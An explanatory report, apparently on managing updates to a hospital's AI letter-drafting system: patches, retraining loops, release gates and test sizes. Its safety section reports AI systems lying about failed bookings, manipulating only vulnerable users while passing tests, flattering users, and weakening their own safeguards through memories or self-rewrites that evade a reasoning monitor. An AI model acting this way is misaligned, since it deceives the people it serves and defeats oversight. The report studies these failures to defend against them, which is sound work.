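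Updating the model on only the newest records did the most damage. The damage was slower when the updates included the original training data or when sceptical clinicians accepted only some of the predictions. The most effective remedy was a crude one, leaving out every new case that the model had predicted as positive. This came closest to removing all the false labels and nothing else, which was possible only in the simulation.

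Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, found no significant difference between many small updates and a few large ones as long as the model kept training on the older data. When a sliding window discarded old records, frequent updates did more harm. A network with four hidden layers deteriorated faster than a simple statistical model when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because it could fit the false labels more closely. Automatic filters were poor at finding those labels, and on one credit risk dataset none did better than chance.

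Both studies tested deliberate worst cases on small prediction models. The 2022 study assumed that every false positive became a recorded outcome, whereas doctors correct many faulty letters. Even so, the results give the hospital good reason to keep a fixed set of letters from before it introduced the system and include them in every retraining run.

Later work covers other ways a model can affect its data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) considers a risk score that already prompts treatment. If the treatment works, high-risk patients do well, and a new score trained on their outcomes will underestimate their risk. Once the new score replaces the old one, those patients may lose the treatment that protected them. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) studied retraining after real clinical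 use and suggests that leaving out outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce this bias.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied what happens when people, such as college applicants, also change their behaviour to suit the model. They proved that if human labels are scarce enough compared with the model's own, the model will eventually accept everyone. In many of their datasets, this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 model labels. A more immediate concern for the hospital is that nurses may learn to phrase notes to get the best drafts.

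The measured error can fall while all this happens. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) presents a theory in which a model's errors on its own data can shrink to zero because the data increasingly consists of its predictions. A correction rate close to zero would then be a reason to check letters that doctors wrote without a draft.

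### What each timescale contributes

Research on human movement shows how a fast process can hide a slow one without changing it. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, asked 14 people to reach for a target while a robot arm pushed their hands sideways. They modelled the adaptation as the sum of two processes:

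$$x_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow 0.59\,x_{\text{fast}} + 0.21\,e, \qquad x_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow 0.992\,x_{\text{slow}} + 0.02\,e,$$

where $e$ is the error on the latest movement. The fast process learns about ten times as much from each error but loses half of it in one or two movements. The slow process takes about 86 movements to lose half.

After the participants had adapted, the robot briefly pushed the other way, until the original adaptation seemed to be gone. The robot then held each movement almost straight, so there was virtually no error to learn from. The participants began to push against the original force again. This rebound grew over 10 to 20 movements and then faded.

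With the fitted values, about four movements against the opposite force bring a fully learned adaptation close to zero in total. At that point, the slow process is still at about +0.50 and the fast one at −0.51, on a scale where 1 would cancel the original force completely. The fast process then fades, so the old habit returns, although the rebound in the experiment was smaller than calculated.

A model's habit of writing long letters could return in the same way once an instruction to keep them short expired. The fast process in the experiment faded gradually, but patches don't, so the habit could return all at once.

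Two speeds may also be too few. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* argues that they can't explain skills people build over days or years, and its results support an additional, very slow process. A deployed system could likewise have patches that change daily, a small adapter that the hospital retrains monthly, and a base model that its developer replaces yearly. The hospital would need to let each layer settle before adjusting the next.

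*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the contributions of fast and slow correction more directly. It presents a model that predicts how a robot will move and adapts when, for example, the robot picks up an unexpected weight. The fast correction responds at once and loses 20% of its strength at each time step. The slow correction builds up over several steps and doesn't decay. The researchers switched off each correction in turn and measured the error in predictions up to 40 steps ahead.

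| Change to the system | Effect on error across the simulated datasets |
|---|---|
| No fast correction | 5.2% to 60.9% higher at step 1 |
| No slow correction | 9.9% to 37.6% higher at step 40 |
| Error signals from another sequence | 23.3% to 149.0% higher on average over several horizons |

Removing either the fast or the slow correction changed the error at the other's end of the range by at most 4.9%. Delaying the error signals by four steps raised the average error on every dataset, which is consistent with what the delay equation implies about old measurements. On three datasets, the slow correction moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far after a lasting change as before it, but no farther after a brief disturbance such as a knock. The two responses differ partly because the slow correction's update takes the fast correction's current state as an input. The hospital equivalent is recording which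 patches were active when a doctor made a correction.

Neither study used human corrections of a language model. The robot received a measured error at every step, while the hospital may learn of a missed allergy months later or never. The results support having two speeds, but the hospital can't use them to determine how many days its patches need.

### Setting waiting periods and step sizes

A workable schedule might allow one week after a release for patches to settle, four weeks for collecting corrections, and two for training and testing. Every correction in the training set would then concern the model in use, and a new version would come out every seven weeks. The hospital should not change the relevant patches during collection. An urgent safety patch is an exception, and the hospital should analyse corrections from before and after it separately.

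Waiting for up-to-date corrections can be quicker than retraining on old data in small steps. With up-to-date corrections and $\eta = 0.8$, the 10-hour error falls to 2 hours after one cycle and 0.4 hours after two, or about three months. A hospital that retrained monthly on data one version old, and kept $\eta$ at 1/4 to avoid oscillation, would need six months to get the error below 1 hour. Small steps make sense when the hospital can't avoid the delay, such as when outcomes take months to arrive.

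The hospital can find $\eta$ for each type of error from the same comparison of raw outputs it uses to decide how far to cut a patch. If the step was too large, the hospital can merge the new model with the old one to apply only part of the change.

A fixed schedule can also lead to retraining when nothing has changed. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, in *Learning, fast and slow: a two-fold data-based model adaptation algorithm*, describe an alternative for a simulated energy plant. A fast component continuously corrects the slow model's remaining error, and the system trains a new slow model only when a control chart indicates unfamiliar conditions. The chart's limit is set so that 99.73% of normal readings fall within it. The combination was more accurate than standard adaptation methods. A hospital could similarly chart the raw error for each type of mistake and postpone retraining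 while the charts stay within their limits.

### Separate thresholds for adding and removing a patch

Using one error-rate threshold for both adding and removing a patch makes patches switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 2%, the model's raw error rate on allergies is also 2%, and the hospital checks 500 relevant raw outputs a month. It will find 10 errors on average, but the count will often be higher or lower by chance. The patch could therefore change status every other month even though the model hasn't changed.

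With thresholds of 3% for adding the patch and 1% for removing it, chance alone would trigger an addition about one month in 20 and a removal about one month in 35. Requiring two months in a row past the threshold would make false alarms rarer but slow the response.

Both decisions have to use raw outputs. A patch that works brings the served error rate close to zero, so a rule based on served letters would remove every successful patch and add it back when the errors returned. For severe errors, the hospital should make patches easy to add and hard to remove. One confirmed case of a missed penicillin allergy is enough to justify adding an instruction, but removing it should require the much larger test needed for rare errors.

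### Signs of oscillation in logs

An ordinary correction rate can hide an oscillation because it ignores the direction of each correction. If the error goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, its size goes 10, 10, 0, 10, 10, 0, 10, which looks like a single problem that keeps disappearing and coming back. The hospital should therefore log whether each correction made the letter longer or shorter, and whether it added or removed a warning.

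| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints reverse after every release, such as "too long" and then "too short" | Both loops are correcting the same error, or the steps are too large | Raw and served outputs of the last two versions |
| Complaints reverse about every three releases | Training data is about one version old | The model version in each training record |
| The same patch disappears and returns | One threshold governs both decisions, or two authors disagree | The patch's edit history |
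| Served errors stay level while raw errors grow | Patches are compensating for damage from retraining | Recent versions with no patches active |
| Corrections become rarer while drafts drift away from letters that doctors write unaided | The model's own text dominates the training data | The share of training letters that somebody really checked |

At one release every seven weeks, a six-release cycle takes about ten months, which is too long for the hospital to wait for a repeat before acting. If one type of error changes direction after two successive releases, that is reason enough to halve the step and check the age of the training data. The hospital should look for these reversals in each ward separately, because opposite swings in different wards can cancel out in the average.

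Some swings in errors come from outside the loops. Influenza lengthens stays every winter, and new junior doctors may edit letters differently from their predecessors. The hospital can test for this by keeping an old version of the model and running it, without patches, on each month's requests. If the old version's errors rise and fall in the same way, changing the speed of either loop won't help.

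## How learning from corrections can weaken a system's safeguards

Suppose a palliative care doctor asks the hospital's system for a letter with a morphine dose far above the usual starting dose, and the system asks for confirmation first. The doctor objects that this patient has taken morphine for months, so the hospital stores the instruction "write the dose the doctor gives". That instruction is right for this patient, but a week later a doctor on another ward types 100 mg instead of 10 mg, and the system writes the letter without asking for confirmation.

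A narrower scope would have prevented this error, but corrections overall tend to favour compliance. Doctors will probably object to an unnecessary refusal, but they have no reason to correct a letter that the system should have questioned, because they got what they asked for. *WildReward* found that some users also complain about correct refusals. After a year, the correction memory may hold hundreds of reasons to go ahead and hardly any to stop, even if every entry is accurate.

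### Harmless memories and unsafe actions

An agent's memories can weaken its safeguards even when nobody has objected to a refusal. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents completed harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They saved what they learned as text and retrieved it for later tasks, while their parameters stayed the same. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured the share they carried out. The table shows this share for five of the seven models, before and after they received memories from harmless tasks.

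| Model | Harmful browser tasks, before | After | Hazardous household tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The other two models also got worse on both sets, and all seven got worse on a third set of 657 web tests. The browser set has only 100 tasks, so Claude's rise amounts to six tasks, but 21 changes in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

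In a second experiment, the agents added to their memories as they worked. Unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its initial safety level. In a longer run with Qwen3-32B, the share of harmful instructions the agent carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps.

Longer prompts don't explain the result. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with memories, 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, and 37% with neither.

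Annotators then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to get a task done, and some included steps that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In a minority of cases, including 39% of Claude's household cases, the memory had only fixed the format of the agent's output. In those cases the agent had previously been safe because it couldn't complete the task, so part of the measured decline in safety is a gain in competence. A reminder to be careful may not help there, because the agent may never have been careful.

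Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a much larger drop in refusals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems and summarised its strategies over three rounds. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded. The same strategies raised the share of software problems it solved from 46% to 60%, so an organisation that measured only performance would have kept them.

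In both studies, the agents learned from their own experience, not from human corrections. Doctors' corrections could have the same effect because they also mostly describe how to complete a letter, but neither study tested this.

### Shortcuts that users rewarded

A memory can also record that users liked something they shouldn't have received. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained invented records of past actions and users' ratings, followed by a new request for which the most popular action was wrong. In one, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings. In another, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

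None of the seven models chose an unsafe action when it had no memory. With the records in the prompt, unsafe choices in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judged by another model, and human judges agreed with nearly all of its verdicts. Some models did better when the stakes were obvious. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, although that advice had low ratings in the records.

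One bad experience may be enough to start this. Shao and colleagues also ran 100 rounds of simulated customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. It then received a high rating for refunding an unreasonable request, and did far worse on the test at round 60. This was a single run with simulated customers, so it can't show how often such declines happen. Something similar could happen in a hospital if a doctor praised a letter for leaving out an uncertain diagnosis and the system stored the omission as good practice.

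*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied biased feedback more systematically. It tested nine models on 108 questions about subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and on 83 tasks that required tools. Each model started with a memory that mixed accurate entries with misleading ones, such as a claim that a medicine relieves headaches, without a warning about who shouldn't take it. After each of three rounds, the system stored the model's answer. In half the tests, a language model played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

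Without this feedback, the average share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 76.2% in the first round to 75.2% in the third. With feedback, it rose from 76.2% to 85.5%. These averages come from the published scores for each model. The share started high because of how the researchers built the memory, so the figures show the effect a contaminated memory can have, not how often one arises.

Memory clearly made answers to the questions less safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 21.2% of third-round questions without memory and 55.0% with it. On the tool tasks, removing memory made almost no difference to the two models compared. Qwen3-32B failed 89.2% of third-round tasks with or without it. The misleading or sensitive information that the tools returned probably caused these failures.

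### Patches that override safety instructions

A patch and a safety instruction are often in the same prompt, and when they conflict, the model can't follow both. Suppose the hospital's standing instructions are to leave psychiatric history out of letters to employers. A doctor complains that a letter to a GP lacks detail, and the hospital adds the patch "always include the full history". When an employer's occupational health department asks for a letter, the two instructions conflict, and the model may follow the patch because of the word "always".

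*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistants worked with 89 files about an invented person's e-mail, health, finances and travel. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant worked through five tasks, during which it could rewrite one part of its own setup (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). It then took five safety tests with rewriting switched off. Language-model judges took the place of a user and told the assistant whether it had completed each task. They scored safety separately and never told the assistant the result.

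Failures often occurred when a new rule containing "always" or "all future" took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the prompt. Assistants failed 55.8% of the tests after changing their tools, compared with 38.8% after changing their instructions and 37.1% after changing their memory procedures. One rewritten tool removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. A pharmacist reading the hospital's patches might notice a dangerous "always" in a rule but miss a changed default in a tool's code.

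Across all the candidate safety tests that Das and colleagues tried, assistants that had changed themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%), while unchanged assistants failed 833 (24.2%). The headline result shows a larger gap, 316 failures in 720 tests compared with none, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistants passed. The difference of eight percentage points across all candidates is a better estimate of the harm, though it may still be too high because the search kept revising the tests to find cases where only the changed assistant failed. The changes also raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, which is why an assistant would keep them.

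### When retraining makes the lesson permanent

If the hospital retrains the model on letters written while the morphine patch was active, the model may become less likely to question doses on every ward, including those where nobody complained, and deleting the patch won't undo that. Deliberately corrupted feedback is dangerous in the slow loop because retraining can spread its effects in the same way.

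Training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had generated, and all of them became less safe. Two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually, unlike the customer service agent, whose safety collapsed suddenly. When the researchers inspected one of these models' training data, they found only ordinary coding tasks.

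They also compared two ways of training that model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It responded safely to 63.5% of test requests after reinforcement learning, and to 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning on its correct solutions. This suggests a risk for a hospital that fine-tunes only on signed letters, because those letters contain no examples of when to stop and ask. The feedback in this experiment came from running the code, though, so doctors' corrections could have a smaller or larger effect.

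An output rule can hide the loss of a safeguard in the model itself. If the rule holds back every letter with a suspicious dose, nobody may notice that the model has stopped flagging such doses until somebody switches the rule off.

### Training on users' approval

Training a model to earn users' approval can also weaken its safeguards, even though this involves no stored lesson and often no correction. Cursor's Composer exploited flaws in how software calculated its rewards, whereas a model trained for approval can exploit flaws in the user's judgement.

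Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

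Most worryingly, when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Recognising them was easier than it would be in practice, because each user came with a written background that implied they were either gullible or independent. But a deployed assistant with a long memory of each user may have similar clues. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on common tests for flattery and toxicity.

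Later evidence from real users shows milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model using heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a smaller model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared versions of the model in a live test with at least a million prompts for each.

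| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Effect on automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | Helpfulness slightly lower, safety lower |
| 0.3 | 28% more | Helpfulness lower still, safety about as low |

Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's experiments, although its introduction says that training maintained them. One reason is that the prediction model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only slightly. The chatbot's tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and when hearts were given too much weight, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often left a heart at the end of a conversation.

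Researchers disagree about how much training on user approval contributes to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. *Position* (2026) argues for the usual explanation, that flattery predictably results from rewarding answers that affirm the user. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known example. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces three open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) through every stage of training and concludes instead that flattery arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. It adds that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions.

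*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence. One early study found flattery in pre-trained models, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. A mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows how preference training can amplify a bias already in the data. Both can be true if models pick up flattery early and training on approval then increases it. The second effect matters more for the hospital, because it will receive a model that has already been through the earlier stages and can decide only whether further training rewards the model for doctors' approval.

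### What countermeasures achieved

The table lists each tested countermeasure with the failure it addresses. The last column gives the loss of usefulness where a study measured it. The figures for Xie and colleagues are third-round averages without biased feedback.

| Failure | Countermeasure | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies past behaviour | A prompt saying that memories are "for reference only" (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals of malicious code rose from 54.4% to 66.9%; unsafe shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4% | None on 50 coding problems |
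| The agent trusts misleading memories | Safety instructions in the prompt (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe answers fell from 75.2% to 54.5% on questions, and from 84.3% to 83.4% on tool tasks | |
| The same | Those instructions plus a tool for repairing memory (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe answers fell to 35.4% on questions and 75.7% on tool tasks | |
| Memory contains only reasons to act | Storing refusals as well (Zhao and colleagues) | Much smaller rise in unsafe behaviour | Clearly lower success on harmless tasks |
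| A new rule overrides a safety instruction | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning (Das and colleagues) | Stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs | Stopped 11 of 113 safe outputs |
| Retraining weakens refusals | More training, on 1,000 pairs of safety examples (Shao and colleagues) | Safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level | Extra computation |

#### Rules that patches cannot override

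Prompts that ask for caution help, but other text in the model's input can outweigh them. The "reference only" prompt recovered just over a quarter of the refusals that Shao and colleagues' coding agent had lost. A rule that no patch can override has to run in software that patches can't edit. For example, an output check could hold any letter with a dose above a fixed limit. None of the four studies tested this kind of rule.

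Das and colleagues' monitor comes closest. It uses small classifiers to find suspicious passages in the model's written reasoning, then uses GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the risk is still present. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory procedures but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools, where the reasoning can look harmless because the fault is in the tool. It also needs access to the model's reasoning, which was encrypted for Grok 4.3.

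False alarms would be a burden when unsafe letters are rare. If 50 of 5,000 letters a month were unsafe and the monitor performed as it did in the study, it would stop about 35 unsafe letters and 480 safe ones, so only about one in 15 of the stopped letters would be unsafe.

Storing refusals addresses the bias toward action more directly, but it also made Zhao and colleagues' agents refuse harmless tasks. The hospital could store milder examples, such as cases where the right response was to ask the doctor to confirm the dose. An unnecessary question does less harm than an unnecessary refusal, although this needs testing.

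#### Tools for repairing memory

The repair tool produced the largest improvement on questions. It lets the agent rewrite a misleading entry before answering, so the error doesn't return in the next round. But the agents could also search the web while answering, which may explain some of the improvement. Biased feedback made the tool less effective, raising the average share of unsafe answers from 35.4% to 49.9%. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading entries from one round to the next.

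The repair tool can make responses less safe. Xie and colleagues repeated some tests with A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system. On tool tasks without feedback, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses in 72.3% of third-round cases with no defence and 84.3% with the repair tool. In a hospital, an agent that can rewrite memories can also rewrite a doctor's accurate correction, so it would be safer to let the agent propose a repair and have the ward pharmacist approve it.

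#### Safety tests after memory changes

Shao and colleagues recommend a safety test before any change to an agent's memory takes effect, but they did not measure whether such tests prevent harm. The failures appeared quickly, which supports the recommendation. Zhao and colleagues saw most of the damage early, and the customer service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds. A hospital that tested safety only when it retrained would have missed both failures for weeks.

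A small test can miss uncommon failures, as it can when the hospital retires a patch. If a patch makes the system mishandle 2% of the requests it should refuse or question, a test with 50 such requests has a 36% chance of showing no failures. The hospital should run the tests with all the patches active, because Zhao and colleagues found that the unsafe rate rose with the number of memories in the prompt, even though each memory was harmless.

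The tests should also include different kinds of users. Williams and colleagues' model behaved well with 98% of its users, so it would have passed a test that never mentioned a dependent or easily persuaded person.

#### Expiry dates

None of the four studies measured the effect of expiry dates. An expiry date would limit how long a single bad patch, such as the morphine instruction, could do harm. It would do less about the gradual effect of harmless memories, because new entries of the same kind would replace the expired ones. Retrieving fewer entries looks more promising there. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine memories per task behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three. Neither measure helps once a lesson has been trained into the model's parameters.

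#### Defences against approval-seeking

Countermeasures have worked least well for training on approval. Han and colleagues added a separate safety reward, but the safety score still fell. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used a language model to remove problematic conversations before training. This worked somewhat better, but in some settings the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

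A hospital can avoid most of this by not using doctors' approval as a reward. It can check a doctor's edit or written reason against the notes before training on it, but a thumbs-up shows only that the doctor was pleased.

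## Approving, testing and reversing changes in high-stakes use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had done well in its tests. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account, describes how the update came to be released.

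### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

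Before the release, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

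The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal used in training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained a model on doctors' approval and then tested it by asking doctors whether they liked it.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
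|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the instructions in one night to limit the damage retraining had done, and says the change reduced much of the harm. The rollback took a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI doesn't describe how it tested the new instructions.

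Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also began adding tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. A hospital's equivalent of the first commitment is a named person who can stop a release because something seems wrong, without needing a measurement to justify the decision.

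### A release gate for each loop

A *release gate* is a set of tests and approvals that a change must pass before it reaches users. A narrow patch needs a lighter gate than a new model. The hospital could start with the following procedure.

| | New patch | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The author and a second person with authority over the subject, such as the ward pharmacist | A clinical safety lead who had no part in the training, after the pharmacy and the affected departments have read the results |
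| Tests | The patch's own cases and look-alikes, known severe errors, and requests the system should refuse or question, all with the other patches active | The same tests with patches on and off, ordinary letters from each ward, and comparisons with the current version and a fixed older one |
| First use | One ward | Drafts that no doctor sees, then 5% of letters, 25% and finally all |
| Rollback trigger | One severe error that the patch caused | One severe error that the old version doesn't make, or 15 corrections in 500 letters |
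| Reversal | Switch off the patch and any copies | Restore the old model with the patches it was tested with |

In an emergency, one person alone could activate a patch that only makes the system more cautious, such as a rule that holds letters with a suspicious dose. A second person should review it the same day. A patch that removes a check, such as the instruction to write whatever dose the doctor gives, should always wait for a second person's approval.

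A new model first goes through *shadow running*, in which it drafts a letter for every request but doctors see only the old model's draft. A month of this produces 5,000 pairs of drafts. Software can pick out the pairs that differ in a drug, dose or allergy, and a pharmacist can read those. The new model puts no patient at risk during this stage, although the hospital pays for twice the computation. Shadow running can't show how doctors will react to the new drafts, so the hospital still needs a limited release.

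A new model that writes 5% of letters will write 250 a month. If it makes an error in 1% of letters, the error has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in that month. If doctors catch 70% of such errors, they have an 83% chance of correcting it at least once. For an error in 0.1% of letters, those chances are 22% and 16%. A limited release reduces the number of patients a fault can reach, but provides little evidence about rare faults.

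The trigger of 15 corrections assumes that doctors correct 2% of the old model's letters. A new model that was equally good would set it off about 8% of the time, and one that needed twice as many corrections would set it off about 90% of the time. An unnecessary rollback delays the hospital by a few days, so the 8% false alarm rate is tolerable. Collecting 500 letters takes two months when the new model handles 5% of letters and 12 days when it handles 25%, which is a reason to keep the first stage short if nothing severe happens. The trigger misses errors that doctors don't notice, so planted errors should continue throughout the release.

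Software can carry out the rollback as soon as the trigger is met, provided the hospital keeps the old model running until the release is complete. Somebody then has to check the letters that patients and GPs have already received. If the hospital finds the fault four days after a full release, there are about 670 letters to check, compared with about 33 at the 5% stage. To identify these letters, the hospital has to log the model version and active patches for every letter, including those that nobody corrected.

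### How many tests a release needs

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of cases. It will pass $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests, all passed | Failure rates ruled out | Bad letters a month at that rate |
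|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 0.5 |

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could therefore still produce 50 bad letters a month. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,740 if the hospital allows one.

A good model can also fail such a strict gate. A model with a true failure rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the limit that the gate is meant to establish, has only a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure.

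The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the system will receive. Three thousand variations on ten letters give much less assurance than 3,000 different letters. The markers also miss some failures. If they catch 70%, a perfect score on 3,000 tests rules out only failure rates above about 0.14%. If the hospital spreads 300 tests evenly over ten wards, each ward gets 30, so the failure rate on any one ward could still be almost 10% even if every test passes.

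The hospital can learn more from its tests by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose one letter in 50 concerns a patient with a penicillin allergy. If the model passes 300 tests on such patients, the hospital can rule out a failure rate above 1% for them, equivalent to one in 5,000 of all letters. It would need 15,000 randomly chosen letters to include as many allergy cases.

### Gradual decline over many updates

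If an approval test compares each version only with the one before it, small drops in quality can add up to a large one. Suppose the first model handles 95% of test cases correctly, and a hospital allows each update to score up to one percentage point lower than its predecessor. After ten updates that each lose one point, the model handles only 85% correctly, although every update passed.

The hospital can't set the allowance to zero, because scores vary by chance. If it tests each version on 1,000 new cases, the difference between two equally good versions will have a standard deviation of about one point. A gate with no allowance would reject about half of the updates that were exactly as good as the old model.

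The remedy is to compare every update with a fixed reference version as well. If $s_k$ is the score of version $k$, the two rules are

$$\text{previous version: } s_k \ge s_{k-1} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{fixed reference: } s_k \ge s_0 - 1.$$

The first rule allows a loss of ten points over ten updates, and the second allows a loss of one point, apart from measurement error. The hospital should keep the reference model as well as its score. The test cases have to change as drugs and guidelines change, and the hospital will need to rerun the reference model on the new cases to get a comparable score.

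A fixed reference becomes too lenient if the model improves. Once the score reaches 98%, a limit of 94% would allow a loss of four points. The hospital can make a better version the new reference, but it should first confirm the improvement on new cases. If ten equally good versions are each tested on 1,000 cases, the highest score will, by chance, be about one point too high on average.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. They know it from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last approved one. *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies bio-creep in software that updates automatically. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules with no guarantee about errors. The paper also presents two policies that limit bad approvals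 over the whole series of updates. Each test uses up some of the allowed risk of error, and successful approvals restore part of it. In the simulations, these policies controlled bad approvals without blocking many useful updates. Their guarantee assumes that patients and data sources stay the same, which a hospital can't ensure.

Reusing the same tests is also a problem because, if the hospital adjusts its training each time an update fails, later models will gradually fit those particular cases. *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse* (Feng et al., 2022) presents procedures for reusing a test set while controlling the risk of a false approval. A simpler option is to replace part of the set every few months and keep some cases that only the approvers can see.

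### Updates that disrupt their users

An update can reduce the model's errors and still cause more of them to reach patients. Suppose the old model makes mistakes in 500 of 5,000 letters, all in the line about blood thinners. Doctors know to check that line and catch 90% of the mistakes, so 50 reach patients. The new model makes 250 mistakes, but they are all in the allergy line, which doctors have come to trust. If doctors catch 40% of these, 150 reach patients.

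Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) described this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In experiments with crowdworkers who decided when to accept an AI system's advice, they found that a more accurate update could make the team of person and system perform worse. They proposed a measure of compatibility:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}.$$

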